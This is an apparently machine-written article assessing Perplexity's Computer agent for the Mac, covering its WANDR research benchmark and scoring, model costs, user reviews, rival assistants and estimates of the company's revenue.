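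Two identical opening requests can have different purposes. A user might try a question in the search engine out of curiosity and take it to Computer only when they need a finished document. PPC Land considers the study's design sound but points out that it can't remove the authors' interest in the result. One author, jeremyzyang, presents the study in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* as a step from describing how people use agents to measuring the effects. There is good evidence that Computer does far more work per request than a search engine. The evidence is weaker on how many hours it saves an employer, and it doesn't cover work on a Mac.

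### WANDR, Perplexity's research benchmark

Perplexity also made WANDR, an open-source benchmark for research that is both broad and detailed. It has 500 tasks in areas such as due diligence, literature reviews and finding job candidates. The tasks require 170,495 records in total, about 341 each, according to Video Highlight's *The Most Brutal AI Benchmark Ever Made*. An agent can fail by missing records or by supplying ones it can't support.

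WANDR, which has no fixed answer key, requires each record to contain an item, a web address, excerpts from the page and an answer. According to gmagazine, the grading program reopens the page, checks that it is usable and relevant, then checks that the excerpts appear there and support every part of the answer. Each record passes or fails.

If a task needs 100 records and an agent submits 60, of which 45 pass, its precision is 75% (45 of 60). Its recall is 45% (45 of 100), because the 40 missing records count as zeros. An agent therefore can't do well by submitting only a few easy records. WANDR also has soft scores, which give credit for partly complete entries, and hard scores, which count an entry only if everything under it is correct.

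In the first results, Perplexity's system scored 0.36, Anthropic's about 0.25 and the others less than 0.13. Up to 68% of the pages that agents cited didn't support the claims they were cited for. On the hard score, even Perplexity's system got full credit for about one record in seven.

Perplexity has since used WANDR to compare models. In its July notes, as copied by Releasebot, Claude Opus 5 beat every model except Claude Fable 5 and cost 57% less per task than Fable 5. In August, Grok 4.6 matched Fable 5's score of 0.496 at $7.58 per task, compared with $20.30 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 cost the same in the July comparison, Opus 5 cost about $8.73 per task, so Grok 4.6 scored higher and cost slightly less. Perplexity's later notes don't include a WANDR score for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

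Independent results partly support this ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) scores Grok 4.6 at 61 and Fable 5 at 62 on its general index. The two were also level on a private test of long office tasks. But Opus 5 did better than both, whereas WANDR ranks it below them. A user who chooses a research model based on WANDR might want a different one for preparing documents.

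The price difference matters more to a subscriber than a small difference in score. At the costs per task that Perplexity measured on WANDR, $100 would pay for 13 large research tasks with Grok 4.6 or 4 with Fable 5. The credits Perplexity charges in Computer may not match these costs exactly.

OpenRouter tested one component, Perplexity's search tool, with several models in August. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the tool got 83.4% of individual answers right at an average cost of $0.17 per question. It got 84.0% right with GPT-5.6 Sol at $0.83 and 68.2% with Opus 5 at $2.14. None of the three models completed more than 22% of the tables without an error. Someone comparing invoices can expect the same pattern, with most rows right but rarely the whole table.

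Perplexity's product came first on WANDR, a benchmark that Perplexity designed, which is a reason for caution. Perplexity reduced the problem by publishing the tasks and the grading code, so competitors can rerun the test and object to it. WANDR measures only web research. None of its tasks has an agent read a folder, change a spreadsheet or send a message from a Mac application.

### Reviews by people who used it

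Most detailed reviews cover the cloud service. Ahmed (2026) tried the service for *I Gave Perplexity Computer My To-Do List for a Week* in March, a month before the Mac version came out. On the second day, it started eleven sub-agents at once, researched competitors in three markets, and produced an interactive dashboard in about the time it took to make coffee.

Zieminski has used Computer almost daily since its launch in February. On the first night it produced two small apps, four packets of research and an automation. She writes that she would now complain if that took all night. In her scorecard of 12 November, she gives it 9 out of 10 for turning research into a finished document, and 7 each for building small apps, recurring work, and privacy. She found that it produced first versions of apps quickly, but that getting them to run online could take repeated, expensive attempts. She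 gives it 7.5 overall and recommends it for research-heavy work that the user reviews before sending it out, but advises programmers who need a fixed price per task to skip it.

Reviews of Personal Computer itself are much thinner. AInauten's *I gave Perplexity's agentic AI 5 complex tasks*, a summary online by 23 July, describes a reviewer who gave the agent five multi-step tasks on a Mac and was impressed. It doesn't list the tasks, how long they took or anything that went wrong. AInauten adds that one review is little evidence of how the agent handles long runs, logins and failures, and suggests that small teams start with low-stakes work.

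Five tasks are also too few to show that the agent is reliable. Even if all five succeeded, the result could be luck, since an agent that fails 45% of the time would pass five tasks in a row about once in 20 tries (0.55⁵ is about 0.05). Reviewers are also more likely to publish impressive results than dull ones. A reader would need results from something like 50 varied tasks, with the failures listed, to learn how often the agent can work unattended.

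As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent test of the whole product that covers local files, Mac applications, Comet and the approval prompts together. Researchers have mainly tested web research and resistance to prompt injection, not the work with local files and Mac applications that is the reason to install the agent on a Mac. Until someone tests the whole product, users can get a fairly good idea of whether it pays for itself in their own job by running ten ordinary tasks on copies of real files and recording the credits used and the time spent checking the results.

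The underlying models are more capable than they were a year ago. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, which some Perplexity subscribers can select in Computer. These agents didn't run in Perplexity's software, so the figures don't measure Personal Computer, but they suggest that a strong model still fails to match a professional on most complete projects.

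### Claude Cowork, OpenAI, Gemini and Siri

Personal Computer had close competitors from its first day. Engadget's *Perplexity brings its Personal Computer AI assistant to Mac* compared it in April to Anthropic's Claude Cowork and to OpenAI's Codex, which gained similar abilities the same day. Google and Apple also offer assistants for the Mac, though these began with narrower purposes. The entries below give the rivals' features and prices as of spring 2026, which may have changed since.

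| Product | Whose models | Where it runs | What it can control | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Computer | Several makers' | Mac and Perplexity's cloud, or only the Mac in local mode | Connected folders, Mac applications, Comet, online services | From $20 a month, plus credits |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's | A virtual machine on the Mac, with the model in the cloud | Shared folders, Mac applications, Chrome, online services | From $20 a month |
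| OpenAI's Codex | OpenAI's | Mac, with the model in the cloud | Files, Mac applications, online services | $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus |
| Gemini for Mac | Google's | Google's cloud | At launch, it could view a window the user shared | Free, with higher limits on paid plans |
| Siri | Apple's | Mac and Apple's own servers | Settings, Apple's apps, and actions that other developers offer | Included with the Mac |

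Anthropic's Cowork is the nearest equivalent. It also works on folders the user selects and can operate Mac applications, a feature Anthropic added in March as a preview. The programs Cowork writes run in a virtual machine on the Mac, whereas Perplexity's run in a cloud sandbox. But Cowork's model runs in the cloud, so a user who chooses it to keep documents private gains little.

OpenAI has since added ChatGPT Work, which can share a usage allowance with Codex on the Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI uses the plan's allowance first, then any credits the customer has bought. Perplexity's Pro plan had no such allowance until November, so OpenAI's plan was easier to budget for if someone wanted an agent a few times a week at a fixed price. A heavy user can exceed either company's limit.

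Google's app suited people who wanted help with what was on the screen and would do the clicking themselves. Apple controls both Siri and the operating system, which gives Siri an advantage no subscription can match. But Siri can perform an action in an app only if the developer has described that action. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini and would continue to run on Apple's devices and its own servers.

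The choice of models still distinguishes Perplexity. A Personal Computer user who finds that Claude writes badly can switch to Gemini, which a Cowork user can't do. The fully local mode is another reason to choose Personal Computer, for anyone whose Mac has enough memory. But a person who already pays for Claude or ChatGPT has an agent that can do much of the same work, and would need a particular reason to pay Perplexity another $20 and buy credits. The products can also be used together. Zieminski uses all three companies' tools and reports that Computer can pass tasks to OpenAI's ChatGPT Dots and receive tasks from it.

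### What the release did for Perplexity's revenue

No published figure isolates the effect of the May release. The closest is an estimate by Asplund, at the research firm Sacra, that Perplexity's annualised revenue was $500 million in April 2026. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so the estimate implies about $42 million for the month.

Asplund attributes much of the growth to Computer. Revenue grew by 50% in March, the first full month after Computer's launch, compared with less than 10% a month in the second half of 2025. If April's figure was close to March's, annualised revenue in February was about $333 million. Sacra gives two figures for growth over the year to April, 335% and 354%, which would put annualised revenue a year earlier at $115 million or $110 million.

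Computer was probably only one cause. Perplexity had also cut the Pro plan from unlimited searches to 200 a day and limited its longer research reports to 20 a month, which pushed heavy users towards Max. Credits then let the company earn more from its busiest customers. All of this happened before 7 May, so the wider release can't have contributed to the $500 million.

Opening Personal Computer to Pro subscribers could have raised or lowered Perplexity's revenue. A Max subscriber who had paid $200 a month mainly for the Mac agent could now get it for $20 a month, and Perplexity would need nine new Pro subscribers to replace the lost $180. If that subscriber kept buying 10,000 credits a month, the loss would be $80. To raise annualised revenue by 1% from April's level through subscriptions alone, the company would need about 20,800 new Pro subscribers paying full price. Perplexity has not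 published how many people joined, changed plans or bought credits because of the Mac app.
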